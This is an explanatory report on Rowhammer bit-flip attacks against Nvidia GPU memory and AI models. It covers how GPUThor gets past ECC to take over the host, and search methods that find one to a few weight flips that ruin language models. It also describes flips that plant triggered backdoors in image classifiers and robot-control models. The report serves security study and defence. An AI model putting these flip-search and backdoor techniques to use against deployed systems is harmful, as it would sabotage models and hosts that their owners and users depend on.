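The IOMMU is a hardware unit that partly protects the host by restricting which parts of its memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge take over the host only if the IOMMU is off. GPUBreach also works when it is on, according to the news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

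In August 2026, the Toronto group behind GPUHammer and GPUBreach announced a far more intense attack. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested it on four Nvidia workstation cards with ECC off, hammering four banks on each. The table gives their results next to the counts they compiled from the earlier papers.

| Attack | Card | Flips per bank | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2.0 | 16 |
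| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 94.8 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 377,552 |

Some of the earlier counts differ between sources. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives an average of 129 flips per bank for GDDRHammer instead of 94.8. According to Schneier on Security, GeForge produced 1,171 flips on the cheaper RTX 3060 and 202 on the workstation card.

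Lin and colleagues report that GPUThor produces up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer, but that figure compares GPUThor on their most vulnerable card, the A5000, with GPUHammer on an A6000. In a fairer test, they ran both methods on the same cards, and GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips on the A5000 and about 2,600 times as many on the A6000. GPUHammer itself produced 658 flips on the A5000 and only 22 on the A6000, so much of the 23,500-fold difference comes from the choice of card. Because they tested one card of each model, their results can't show whether A5000s are generally vulnerable or whether theirs was unusually so.

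Even the smaller ratios bring the flip rate in graphics memory close to that in ordinary computer memory, where the best attacks reach 550,000 flips per gigabyte on DDR4. On the A6000, an 8-bit ResNet-18 would now cover about 1,200 vulnerable cells on average instead of 0.2, so attacks that need a dozen chosen flips look feasible when ECC is off. Taking control of the host through an A6000 took almost 22 hours in total with GPUHammer's method and about one minute with GPUThor's.

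### What ECC corrects, detects and misses

ECC stores extra bits, called check bits, with each block of data. Each check bit records whether a certain group of data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and the groups overlap. When the memory reads the block, it recomputes these values and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the combination of mismatched groups identifies it, and the memory restores it. If two bits have flipped, the mismatch reveals an error but not its position, so the hardware can only report it.

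Three flips in one block can produce the same mismatch as a single flip of a different bit. The memory then "corrects" that bit, which was right, records a successful repair and passes on data with four wrong bits, an error called silent data corruption.

*Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes three places where modern memory applies error-correcting codes (ECC): inside the memory chip, on the link between chip and processor, and across the memory system. Nvidia's advice on Rowhammer concerns system ECC, which the owner of a workstation card can switch on or off. Turning it on takes up about 6% of the memory and slows machine-learning inference on an A6000 by up to 10%.

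Nvidia does not publish the details of the error-correcting code for these cards. NVIDIA's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)*, the documentation for a different product, describes 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data. Lin and colleagues inferred from their experiments that the workstation cards use the same proportion, with one check byte for each 16-byte half, and that each half can correct one flip and detect two. This cannot be exactly right, because correcting every single flip and detecting every double flip in 16 bytes of data takes at least nine check bits, and a byte has only eight. The real code must either miss some double flips or combine its check bits in another way, though double flips did lead to reported errors in the experiments.

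### What GPUThor achieved with ECC on

Lin and colleagues showed that GPUThor can defeat ECC on one card, their own A6000. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* credits the attack with defeating ECC and taking control of the host, and lists four cards as affected, which can give the impression that ECC failed on all of them. The other three, the A4000, A4500 and A5000, belonged to a cloud provider that does not let customers turn ECC on, so the team could not test it there. Customers of such a provider cannot follow Nvidia's advice to enable it and have to rely on software, such as integrity checks of the weights.

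The paper's most quoted ECC figures, 387 double flips and 2 triple flips within 16-byte blocks, also come from the tests with ECC off, so they are an estimate of what ECC would have had to handle. The A5000 accounts for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

With ECC on, the A6000 produced 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption. The detected errors occurred about once per hour of hammering, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until somebody reset it. For the A5000, the paper estimates one every 20 minutes. Even the A6000's measured rate could keep a shared GPU out of service for several hours a day if each reset takes about 20 minutes.

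Lin and colleagues also gained full control of the host in two ways. The first used the silent corruption to change a page-table entry without stopping the GPU, and it worked even with the IOMMU on. The second used detected errors, of which 26 out of 94 were suitable. After such an error, programs on the GPU keep running for up to 10 milliseconds before the driver stops them, and the attack finished within that time. This second attack worked only with the IOMMU off, and it assumed that the attacker had already learned a protected address in the host's memory by other means. Both attacks took under two minutes after about four days of preparation, with nobody else using the GPU.

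In April, Sims had already reported in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC could only slow down GDDRHammer. This proved to be a fair warning about the method, but no one had demonstrated it at the time. Lin and colleagues and Kaspersky both say that ECC was enough to stop all GPU attacks before Lin and colleagues' own.

Their exploits against ECC go through page tables and do not alter a model's weights directly. A direct attack would be much harder with ECC on, because the memory repairs any isolated flip when it reads the weight. The attacker would need three flips in the same block, including one in a damaging position. On the A5000, the two triple flips occurred in a quarter of a gigabyte, or about eight per gigabyte, which is half the density of the ordinary flips with which GPUHammer ruined floating-point models. A direct attack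 on such a model may therefore be possible with ECC on, although two events are very weak evidence for a rate. An attack that needs to flip a dozen chosen bits in a quantised model looks infeasible.

Researchers had already used Rowhammer to defeat ECC in ordinary computers, on DDR3 by 2019 and on DDR4 servers in 2025. ECC was therefore likely to fail on a GPU too once somebody could produce enough flips.

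### How Nvidia changed its advice

After GPUHammer, Nvidia urged customers to enable system ECC, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. In its bulletin on *GPUHammer*, AMD also cites ECC as protection for its GDDR6 cards, saying the hardware will either repair the corruption or report it. This advice was sound against the attacks of the time, but it doesn't cover triple flips.

In August 2026 Nvidia issued a new notice, numbered 5873, which OSG (2026) summarised for the administrators of its shared pool of research computers. Nvidia still recommends system ECC but no longer treats it as sufficient. It advises owners to combine ECC with the IOMMU, review which users share a GPU, use data-centre products where they need more assurance, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. Updating the driver does not fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the hardware.

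According to OSG, Nvidia says that a properly configured IOMMU "can block or substantially limit" the route to the host. The GPUThor paper supports only the weaker claim, that the IOMMU limits the route. The IOMMU blocks the attack that uses detected errors, which were far more common, but the attack that used silent corruption worked with the IOMMU on. The silent-corruption attack relies on an event that occurred once in about four days of hammering, so ECC and the IOMMU together still remove most of the opportunities the researchers found. They do not stop an attacker who only wants to crash the GPU.

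Monitoring for a sudden rise in corrected errors should help detect attacks, because an attacker who causes one uncorrectable error will normally cause many correctable ones as well. However, Lin and colleagues found that Nvidia's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrected errors. They consider stronger error-correcting codes, and memory that counts the accesses to each row, better long-term solutions, but nobody yet knows how much these would slow down a GPU.

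### Which GPUs have been tested

All the confirmed flips are on GDDR6 cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation, which came out in 2020. Sims writes that GDDRHammer also affects the next generation, Ada Lovelace, but the only cards the article names with demonstrated flips are the RTX 3060 and the A6000, both from the Ampere generation. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on a range of other GPUs, including several Ada models, and found no flips.

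| GPUs | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060; RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | GDDR6 | flips |
| A10, L4, L40 (data centre) | GDDR6 | no flips found |
| RTX 3080 Mobile; Ada workstation cards | GDDR6 | no flips found |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | no flips found |
| A30, A100 (data centre) | HBM2 or HBM2e | no flips found |
| H100 and later data-centre GPUs | HBM3, HBM3e | no test reported |
| Newest graphics cards | GDDR7 | no test reported |

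The A100 result comes from GPUHammer's weaker method, and GPUThor does not report a new test on that GPU. GPUThor argues that the attack could still matter there because the A100 also relies on a code that corrects one flip and detects two. But that code can fail only if a triple flip occurs, and nobody has shown even a single Rowhammer flip on an A100.

The negative results do not prove that these GPUs are safe. Lin and colleagues hammered only one gigabyte of memory on each additional card, using patterns developed on the cards that did flip. The other cards may have better built-in defences that a different pattern could get past. HBM2 chips have also flipped in laboratory tests cited in *GPUHammer*, after about 20,000 accesses. That threshold is not far above the 12,300 to 15,800 that Lin and colleagues measured on the vulnerable GDDR6 cards. HBM3 and GDDR7 also have error correction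 inside the chip, but attacks on DDR5 have succeeded despite a similar feature.

The physical attack remains unproven on the GPUs that serve most large language models. The evidence is strongest for shared workstation cards, which smaller companies, universities and some cloud providers use to run medium-sized models.

Nobody has publicly reported a Rowhammer attack outside a laboratory, as Sims stated in an article on the April attacks, and OSG's August alert mentions no real incident. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for most kinds of attack, because a flipped weight looks the same as a natural memory error and disappears when somebody reloads the model.

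## Making a large language model useless with a few flips

Llama-3.1-8B, a modest-sized language model, has 320 times as many weights as the image classifier ResNet-50. Many of these weights do overlapping work, so researchers used to assume, according to Guo and colleagues in *SBFA*, that a large language model would tolerate a few wrong ones. A June 2025 study by Almalky, Zhou and colleagues, *How Vulnerable are Large Language Models (LLMs) against Adversarial Bit-Flip Attacks?*, seemed to support this assumption. They tried attacks from computer vision on language models and, according to Guo and colleagues, flipped only the sign bits of floating-point weights. After 500 flips, Qwen-1.8B still scored 94% on SST-2, a test in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

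That result probably depends more on the choice of bits than on the model. A sign flip changes a weight by only twice its magnitude, and most weights in a language model are close to zero. Guo and colleagues ran their own version of progressive bit search on the same model without restricting it to sign bits. After four flips, accuracy had fallen to 73% and the numbers had grown so large that the loss calculation failed. When they allowed only flips that kept each weight within its layer's normal range, 13 flips reduced accuracy to 1%.

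### Three flips in an 8-bit model

In *AttentionBreaker*, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) attacked quantised language models with a search method called GenBFA. They posted a first version of the paper in November 2024, before the sign-bit study came out.

Progressive bit search recomputes every gradient after each flip, which takes a lot of computation and memory for a language model. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, estimate that computing the gradients for Llama-3-8B takes about 68 gigabytes of memory, while the weights alone take 16. GenBFA instead uses a single set of gradients. It scores each weight by a mixture of its size and its gradient's size, then flips the top bits of the best-scoring weights in each layer to find the most sensitive layer.

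This can produce a group of thousands of weights, far too many for a real attack. A genetic algorithm then shrinks the group. It makes many copies of the group, each with some weights removed at random, favours those that still do enough damage with fewer flips, combines them and repeats.

In an 8-bit LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the search found three flips that together reduced accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-choice questions on 57 subjects, from 67.3% to 0% and raised perplexity from about 12 to 472,000. Random flips did similar damage only when they hit about 0.1% of all the bits, or tens of millions.

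Lower precision made the attack harder. The 4-bit version of the model took 28 flips, and BitNet, a model whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, took 45,811. In vision models, by contrast, Rakin and colleagues had found that 4-bit weights gave no consistent protection. GenBFA's counts, like those from progressive bit search, are upper limits on the number of flips needed.

GenBFA's advantage over progressive bit search, the 2019 method, seems to be that it needs less computation, not fewer flips. When Guo and colleagues ran progressive bit search on an 8-bit LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, three flips also reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

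### One flip within the normal range

Guo and colleagues designed SBFA to find a single flip that ruins the model without creating a suspiciously large weight. They give each weight *w* the score

score(*w*) = |∂*L*/∂*w*| × max |Δ*w*|,

where *L* is the loss and Δ*w* is the change that a flip of one of the weight's bits would cause. The maximum covers only flips that leave the weight between the smallest and largest values in its layer. The gradient shows how sensitive the loss is to the weight, and the second factor shows how far one flip can move it.

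The paper's example is an FP16 weight of 0.5 in a layer whose weights range from −1 to 1. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 32,768, which is out of range. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit gives 0.500488, a negligible change. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, a change of 1.0, the largest that a single flip can make while keeping the weight in range.

For a small weight, the best flip is often in a lower exponent bit. Flipping the sign of a weight of 0.05 changes it by only 0.1. Flipping its third-lowest exponent bit multiplies it by 16, which changes it by 0.75, and the new value of 0.8 still looks normal for the layer.

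The search ranks the weights of all layers together, whereas progressive bit search picks one candidate per layer. The search then flips each of the 100 top-ranked candidates in turn, measures the model's accuracy and keeps the most damaging flip. These trials matter more than in progressive bit search, because the ranking score ignores whether a flip would raise or lower the loss.

The search also avoids scoring most weights. No flip within the allowed range can move a weight by more than the full range of its layer, so the gradient multiplied by that range is an upper limit on the score. Once this limit falls below the hundredth-best score so far, the search can skip every weight in the layer with a smaller gradient. In Qwen3-14B, it scored only 15,569 of 14.8 billion weights. The whole search took about 18 minutes on one A100 GPU.

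Guo and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights: five from the Qwen family, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma3-12B. They attacked each model on MMLU and SST-2, giving 14 cases per number format. In BF16, one flip reduced accuracy to 0% in all 14 cases. Between 7 and 62 of the 100 candidate bits were critical, meaning that flipping any one of them alone pushed accuracy below the level of guessing.

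Integer storage gave some protection. When the attack could change only the 8-bit integers, one flip was enough in 11 of the 14 cases. The other cases took three, five and seven flips. The seven-flip case, Gemma3-12B on SST-2, ended at 43% accuracy, close to what guessing would give on a two-choice test. When the attack could also change the floating-point numbers that remain in an "INT8" model, one flip was enough in every case.

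Guo and colleagues measured accuracy on only 100 examples and reported the best of three runs. They also appear to have used the same examples to choose the flip and to measure its damage. Before any attack, the 8-bit Qwen2.5-7B scored 63% on MMLU in one test and 73% in another, which shows how much scores can vary on so few examples.

Even so, sampling chance does not explain the collapses to 0%. A damaged model that could still answer 10% of questions correctly would get all of a random 100 wrong only about once in 38,000 tries. The small sample matters more for the counts of critical bits, since some candidates may have been close to the threshold.

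Guo and colleagues report that SBFA needed one flip where GenBFA needed three, but the comparison is uneven because SBFA could also change floating-point numbers in that test, while GenBFA had attacked only integers. In their integer-only test on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SBFA also needed one flip, which is better evidence that it finds more damaging bits.

### Why 0% is not guessing

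A model that picks one of four answers at random gets about 25% right, and so does a model that always answers "A". To score 0% while still choosing one of the four, a model would have to identify the right answer and avoid it every time, which a damaged weight is very unlikely to cause. More likely, the model no longer produces an answer at all. Guo and colleagues counted a response as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer, so blank lines and meaningless text scored zero.

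The perplexity in the GenBFA experiment supports this explanation. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave all of them equal probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000 per token. If the reported 472,000 is also a per-token figure, the damaged model predicted text worse than uniform guessing would, because it put high probability on the wrong tokens.

How a test scores answers can therefore decide whether a ruined model gets 0% or something near 25%. Guo and colleagues took flips that they had found on MMLU and tested the damaged BF16 models on other tasks:

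| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after | Qwen3-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89%, 0% | 95%, 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23%, 0% | 62%, 0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science, multiple choice) | 79%, 32% | 83%, 41% |

ARC-Easy looks like an exception because the standard software used to score it normally compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, so a model cannot lose points by writing nonsense. Most ARC-Easy questions have four options, so 32% and 41% are better than guessing. Some of the model's knowledge seems to survive the flip, even though the model can no longer write a usable answer.

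### How one weight can matter so much

Research on model compression had already shown that a few weights are irreplaceable, although deleting one weight among billions is usually harmless. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting a single weight to zero could destroy a model's ability to generate text. Perplexity rose by three orders of magnitude, and accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. These "super weights", as they called them, produce unusually large activations, the values that pass between layers.

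Large activations also explain why an error in an ordinary-looking weight can do so much harm. Each output of a layer is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. If the weight for input *x* changes by Δ*w*, the output changes by

Δ*y* = *x* × Δ*w*.

The same flip therefore does more damage when the weight it changes multiplies a large input. In language models, some input positions, called channels, hold extreme values for many different texts. *Rotated Robustness* describes one in OPT-125M that reaches a magnitude of about 6, while the channels around it mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. If a flip changes a weight by 0.5, the output changes by about 3 when that weight multiplies the extreme channel, and by at most 0.1 when it multiplies an ordinary one.

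In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky and colleagues use these outliers to choose which bits to flip without computing gradients. They look for the layer that most changes the spread of the activations, which is the second layer in Llama-2-7B. They score each weight in that layer by multiplying its magnitude by the overall size of the activations in its channel, then test the top bits of the highest-scoring weights one at a time.

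Almalky and colleagues say that the attacker needs to know only the victim model's architecture, not its weights. The attacker searches a public model with the same architecture for vulnerable positions and relies on them staying the same after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). This is plausible if the victim's model started from the same public weights. A model trained from scratch could have its outliers in different channels, so sharing an architecture would probably not be enough.

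The architecture of language models then spreads the error. A transformer, the usual design, keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and updates it in a series of blocks. In the notation of Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, the update is

**h**ᵢ₊₁ = **h**ᵢ + Fᵢ(**h**ᵢ),

where **h**ᵢ is the hidden state that enters block *i* and Fᵢ is what the block computes. Each block adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. An error from the second block therefore stays in the sum unless a later block happens to cancel it, and every later block takes it as input. The skip connections in ResNets carry errors forward in the same way.

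Two other features of language models help the error spread. Attention, the part of a block that combines information from different tokens, can pass an error from one token to later tokens. The model also uses its own output to generate the next token, so one meaningless token makes the next more likely to be meaningless.

Normalisation can make a large error worse. Most language models divide the hidden state by its typical size before a block uses it. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, each with a magnitude of about 1, and an error raises one of them to 10,000. The root mean square, a common measure of typical size, rises from 1 to about 156. Dividing by 156 shrinks the other 4,095 numbers to about 0.006 each, so the useful information almost disappears.

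The locations of the critical bits that SBFA found only partly fit this account. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many were in the second block, in the output matrix of the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Yu and colleagues had found super weights in the same kind of matrix, also in early blocks. But in Gemma3-12B, the critical bits clustered much later, in layers 11 to 17. Guo and colleagues also repeated the Llama search with the most vulnerable matrix excluded from the search and still found 18 critical bits, mostly in the first block, so protecting that matrix alone would not be enough.

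### Random flips that hit a fatal bit

The same weak points explain why random flips occasionally ruin a language model. Almalky and colleagues write in *Invisible Hands* that corrupting random bits does not disrupt language models. This is true of a typical trial, but 26 of the 500 trials with random flips on OPT-125M ended in collapse, and perplexity reached 6,442 in the worst of them. *Rotated Robustness* traced some of these collapses to single flips in weights that all multiplied the same extreme activation channel.

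If each collapse came from one fatal bit, a failure rate of 5.2% at three flips per 10,000 bits implies that about 180 of the roughly 680 million bits in the tested layers are fatal. A single random flip would then have about a one in four million chance of ruining the model. This rough estimate applies to integer weights in one very small model, and random flips in floating-point exponents are more dangerous.

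*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also compared targeted flips with random ones, in models stored as GGUF, a file format popular for running language models on personal computers. Average accuracy was 5.2% after flips in the most damaging group of targeted bits and 57.3% after random flips. Targeted flips did more damage, as in the other studies, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret because the paper calls its attack a single-bit flip but describes the experiment in units of 500 flips. It also counts flips in the file's header, which reduced accuracy to zero, presumably because the software could no longer read the file.

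### Which methods find the most damaging bits

In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing bits. For each of three language models, they took the 64 bits each method ranked highest and flipped each bit separately in an 8-bit version of the weight matrix containing it. Two of the methods, DNL and its one-pass version, come from *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* and need no real text. The table shows how many of the 64 bits raised perplexity to 100 or more when flipped alone. The undamaged models had perplexities between 8 and 14.

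| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One-pass DNL | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| *Invisible Hands* | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *AttentionBreaker* | 64 | 62 | 0 |
| Progressive bit search | 2 | 37 | 4 |

*AttentionBreaker* was by far the best method on two models and useless on the third, so a low count of damaging bits from one method is weak evidence that a model is safe. The test also put some methods at a disadvantage. Progressive bit search picks each new bit for a model that already contains its earlier flips, so its later choices may do little in an undamaged model. An attacker using the *Invisible Hands* method would test the candidates and use the best one, so one or two damaging bits out of 64 may be enough.

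DNL may have done poorly because it was designed for the sign bits of floating-point weights, where a flip turns a large positive weight into an equally large negative one. In an 8-bit integer, flipping the top bit of 127 gives −1, which leaves the weight close to zero instead of at −127.

Gemma-2-2B was the most resistant of the three. Wang and colleagues suggest that its activations may have weaker outliers, but they did not test this. The larger Gemma3-12B was also the hardest model for SBFA when the attack could change only integers, but one BF16 flip reduced that model to 0%.

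On MMLU, the results of Wang and colleagues look milder than those of SBFA because of the scoring. Of the 64 *AttentionBreaker* bits for Llama-2-7B, 61 pushed perplexity above 1,000, but only one cut accuracy by half or more. For 60 of the bits, at least 90% of the model's first output tokens were something other than A, B, C or D. If Wang and colleagues had marked those outputs as wrong, accuracy could not have exceeded 10%. The reported accuracies are higher, so they must have scored the model by which of the four options it ranked highest. Even a ruined model gets about 25% that way, and a fall from Llama-2-7B's original 47.1% to 25% is a relative loss of 47%, just short of half.

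Accuracy can also fail to reflect a change in the model's behaviour. With 53 of the 64 *AttentionBreaker* bits, Llama-2-7B began its answers to more than half of the questions with the same token, often a line break or a blank. A user would notice this at once, but the flips from progressive bit search were harder to spot. At least 14 of them made the model give one answer to more than half of the questions, usually "A", while its accuracy fell by less than a tenth.

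Wang and colleagues then flipped the same positions in nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each builds on one of the three language models, and some had further training that changed the weights. All 64 *AttentionBreaker* bits for Llama-2-7B cut accuracy by at least half in each of the three models built on it, and 62 or 63 of the Mistral bits did the same. In the models built on Gemma, only five or six bits from progressive bit search had that effect.

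The Llama flips look more harmful in the vision-language models than in the original, where only one of the 64 cut accuracy by half. But the image questions were open-ended, so a model that produced nonsense could not score by guessing. The results still show that an attacker can find damaging bits in a public language model and use them against a product built on it, without access to the product's own weights. Wang and colleagues made all these flips in software and did not test whether an attacker could flip the same bits in real memory.

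## Choosing the error: targeted outputs, backdoors and endless answers

A model that produces only gibberish is easy to notice, and its owner can repair it by reloading the weights. An attacker may therefore prefer a model that works normally except for one chosen error. To cause that error, a targeted attack searches for flips that make a particular wrong output more likely, usually with a penalty for damage to other outputs. Progressive bit search instead looks for the flips that raise the loss most, whatever errors they cause. The two objectives can lead to completely different bits in the same model.

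### Turning hens into geese

*T-BFA* adapted progressive bit search to cause targeted errors in 8-bit image classifiers. It searches for bit flips that lower the loss measured against a wrong answer the attacker has chosen.

The attack has three versions, which differ in the images that count towards the loss. In the broadest version, every image should get the attacker's label. A narrower version covers only images of one class and ignores what happens to the others. The "stealthy" version also covers one class but adds a second term, so that the search minimises

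*L*(images of the chosen class, wrong label) + *L*(all other images, correct labels).

On ImageNet, the attacker's label was "goose", and the narrower versions of the attack tried to make the model label hens as geese. The table gives the average number of bit flips and the remaining accuracy. In every case, at least 98% of the targeted images got the wrong label.

| Network | Accuracy before | Everything to goose | Hens to goose | Hens to goose, stealthy |
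|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.2% | 32.6 flips, 0.2% | 16.7 flips, 32.1% | 27.3 flips, 59.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 75.5% | 21 flips, 0.1% | 9.3 flips, 23.7% | 40.3 flips, 58.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0% | 17.3 flips, 0.1% | 13 flips, 1.2% | 45.3 flips, 34.0% |

Without the second term, an attack on one class badly damages accuracy on all the others. In MobileNet-V2, the smallest of the three networks, making the model classify hens as geese destroyed almost all its accuracy on other classes. Adding the term preserved much more accuracy but took between 1.6 and 4.3 times as many flips. Even then, the networks lost between 10 and 38 percentage points of accuracy, which anyone who measured it would notice. These averages come from only three runs, and the flip count for the stealthy attack on ResNet-34 had a standard deviation of 30.

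On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20's accuracy after the stealthy attack ranged from 31.3% to 88.3%, depending on the source and target classes the attacker chose. The paper uses the best result, 88.3%, when it compares the attack with rival methods.

The researchers also made some of these flips physically, with Rowhammer on a computer with DDR3 memory. Two flips made VGG-11, a CIFAR-10 classifier, mislabel 98.6% of one class, and its accuracy on the other classes was still 80.6%.

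### One image, or any image with a trigger

An attacker may need to change the label of only one image, for instance to get one face past a recognition system. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* describes an attack for this purpose. It minimises

λ₁ × (loss for the intended error) + λ₂ × (loss on ordinary images),

with a fixed limit on the number of flips. The loss for the intended error reaches zero once the wrong class outscores the right one by a set margin. The two λs are weights that the attacker chooses. Raising λ₂ preserves more of the model's accuracy, but if it is too high the attack starts to fail. Progressive bit search picks one flip at a time, whereas this method optimises all the candidate bits together, so it can take into account how the flips interact.

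The single-image attack changes only the last-layer weights that produce the scores of the correct class and the target class, so all other scores stay unchanged. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, it took 7.4 flips on average and succeeded in all 1,000 trials, each with a different image. Accuracy fell from 69.50% to 69.41%. The stealthy version of T-BFA took 24.6 flips in the same test and succeeded 79.3% of the time, but it was designed to redirect a whole class of images, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage.

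The accuracy loss of 0.09 percentage points may still reflect considerable damage to the two classes involved, because it corresponds to 45 of the 50,000 validation images and those classes together have only 100. On CIFAR-10, where two classes make up a fifth of the images, the same attack lowered ResNet-20's accuracy by about four percentage points.

VGG-16 was much harder to attack on ImageNet and took 69.9 flips. Each class score in its last layer is a sum over 4,096 inputs, compared with 512 in ResNet-18, so one weight has less influence on the result.

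The second attack in the paper plants a backdoor, so the model behaves normally unless an image contains a trigger, here a small square patch of coloured pixels. The attacker designs the patch and chooses the flips together, so that the patch strongly activates the parts of the model that the flips change. In the 8-bit ResNet-18, 3.4 flips made the model assign the attacker's label to 95.6% of images with the patch, and accuracy on images without it fell by only 0.05 percentage points. VGG-16 took 164.6 flips.

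The backdoor affects any image that carries the patch, yet in ResNet-18 it took fewer flips than changing the label of one image. The patch does part of the work, and a larger patch does more of it. The paper tested several sizes on an 8-bit ResNet-20, using CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels:

| Patch size in pixels | Flips | Success | Accuracy without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 14.9 | 95.0% | 51.8% |
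| 10 × 10 | 4.3 | 95.7% | 88.8% |
| 14 × 14 | 0.4 | 99.8% | 92.0% |
| 16 × 16 | 0.1 | 99.99% | 92.2% |

An average of 0.1 flips over ten trials means that nine of the ten needed no flips. A patch that covers a quarter of the image fools the original model, so the result shows almost nothing about bit flips. A low flip count for a backdoor therefore means little unless the researchers also report how often the trigger works on the original model.

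### Building a backdoor from the flips that memory produces

The backdoor simulations leave out the unwanted extra flips that Rowhammer causes in real memory. Such flips weakened even the attack by Yao and colleagues, which aimed only to ruin the model. They are a greater risk to a backdoor because they can also destroy the normal behaviour that hides it.

In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with OneFlip, an earlier backdoor attack that needs only one chosen flip in a floating-point model. They tried it on three DDR4 memory modules from different manufacturers. With ResNet-20, the attack worked well on the module with the fewest weak cells. On the module with the most, the trigger worked on only 66.7% of images, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.2% to 64.2%. VGG-16's accuracy fell on all three modules, from 93.3% to between 52.5% and 75.2%.

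ROBBIN accounts for the unwanted flips from the start. The attacker first records which cells flip on the victim's memory module. The search then scores each group of flips by its combined effect on the trigger's success and on ordinary accuracy, and discards groups that do too much damage.

On all three modules, this produced backdoors that worked about 90% of the time or more. The 8-bit ResNet-20 took between 70 and 86 flips, and its accuracy fell from 90.7% to an average of 85.4%. VGG-16 took between 201 and 434 flips and lost about two percentage points of accuracy. In simulation, the triggered attack from *Versatile Weight Attack* had needed only 4.5 flips on an 8-bit ResNet-20 with a patch of the same size. Most of the flips in ROBBIN are probably not needed for the backdoor, but the attacker has to accept them because they occur together with the useful ones in memory.

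Here too, the trigger accounts for much of the attack's success. Roy and colleagues report that, with the patch alone, the undamaged 8-bit ResNet-20 gave the attacker's label to 62% of images and the floating-point version to 49%. Bit flips on one module raised these rates to 95% and 90%. The flips therefore added 33 and 41 percentage points, a substantial increase but much smaller than the final rates suggest.

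On an 8-bit ResNet-50 tested with ImageNet, the trigger worked on 97.7% of images, and accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.9%. ResNet-50 normally classifies 76% to 81% of ImageNet images correctly, so the 88.8% probably comes from a subset of the images or a more lenient measure. It is also unclear how much the bit flips contributed to the trigger's success, because there is no figure for the patch alone.

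### A robot that fails when it sees a red mug

*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in two models that control robots, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7. These models take camera images and a written instruction and produce the robot's next movements. The trigger was an ordinary red mug, and the aim was to make the robot fail at its task whenever the mug was in view. The attacker could not choose what the robot did instead.

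The attack flipped 68 bits in 16-bit weights, divided between two objectives. Sixty flips made one of the model's internal channels respond strongly to the mug and weakly to everything else. The other eight increased that channel's effect on the robot's movements. Only the first objective had to preserve normal behaviour, so the search for the last eight flips could simply maximise disruption when the mug was present.

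With the red mug in view, the two models completed between 75.5% and 97.2% of tasks in four simulated task sets before the bit flips, and at most 9.9% afterward. The flips reduced success by at most 1.5 percentage points when no objects were added, and by up to 6 points when other objects were in view but the red mug was not.

The channel did not perfectly distinguish the trigger mug from an orange one. With an orange mug, OpenVLA-OFT completed only 65% to 83% of tasks, compared with more than 92% with green, blue and yellow mugs. Testing the model with several harmless objects could therefore reveal that something is wrong, even if the tester does not know the trigger.

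Zhao and colleagues also ran progressive bit search on the same part of OpenVLA-OFT with a single objective that combined disruption and preservation. The attack had almost no effect with 68 flips, as the robot still completed 97.3% of tasks with the mug in view. Splitting the problem seems to have been essential, although a better search for the combined objective might narrow the gap.

### Fluent but wrong answers

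A language model has no fixed list of labels, so an attacker first has to decide what counts as a wrong answer. Raising the ordinary loss doesn't work if the text has to stay readable. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss, so any flip that raises the loss also raises perplexity, and a model with very high perplexity produces gibberish.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, avoid this conflict by counting only the words that carry the content of the model's original answer. For a question about the tallest mountain, these include "Everest", "Himalayas" and "Nepal", but not "the" or "in". The search minimises

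(Σ probability of the key words)² + perplexity.

The first term makes the original answer less likely, and the second keeps the text readable. Two simple questions were enough to guide the search.

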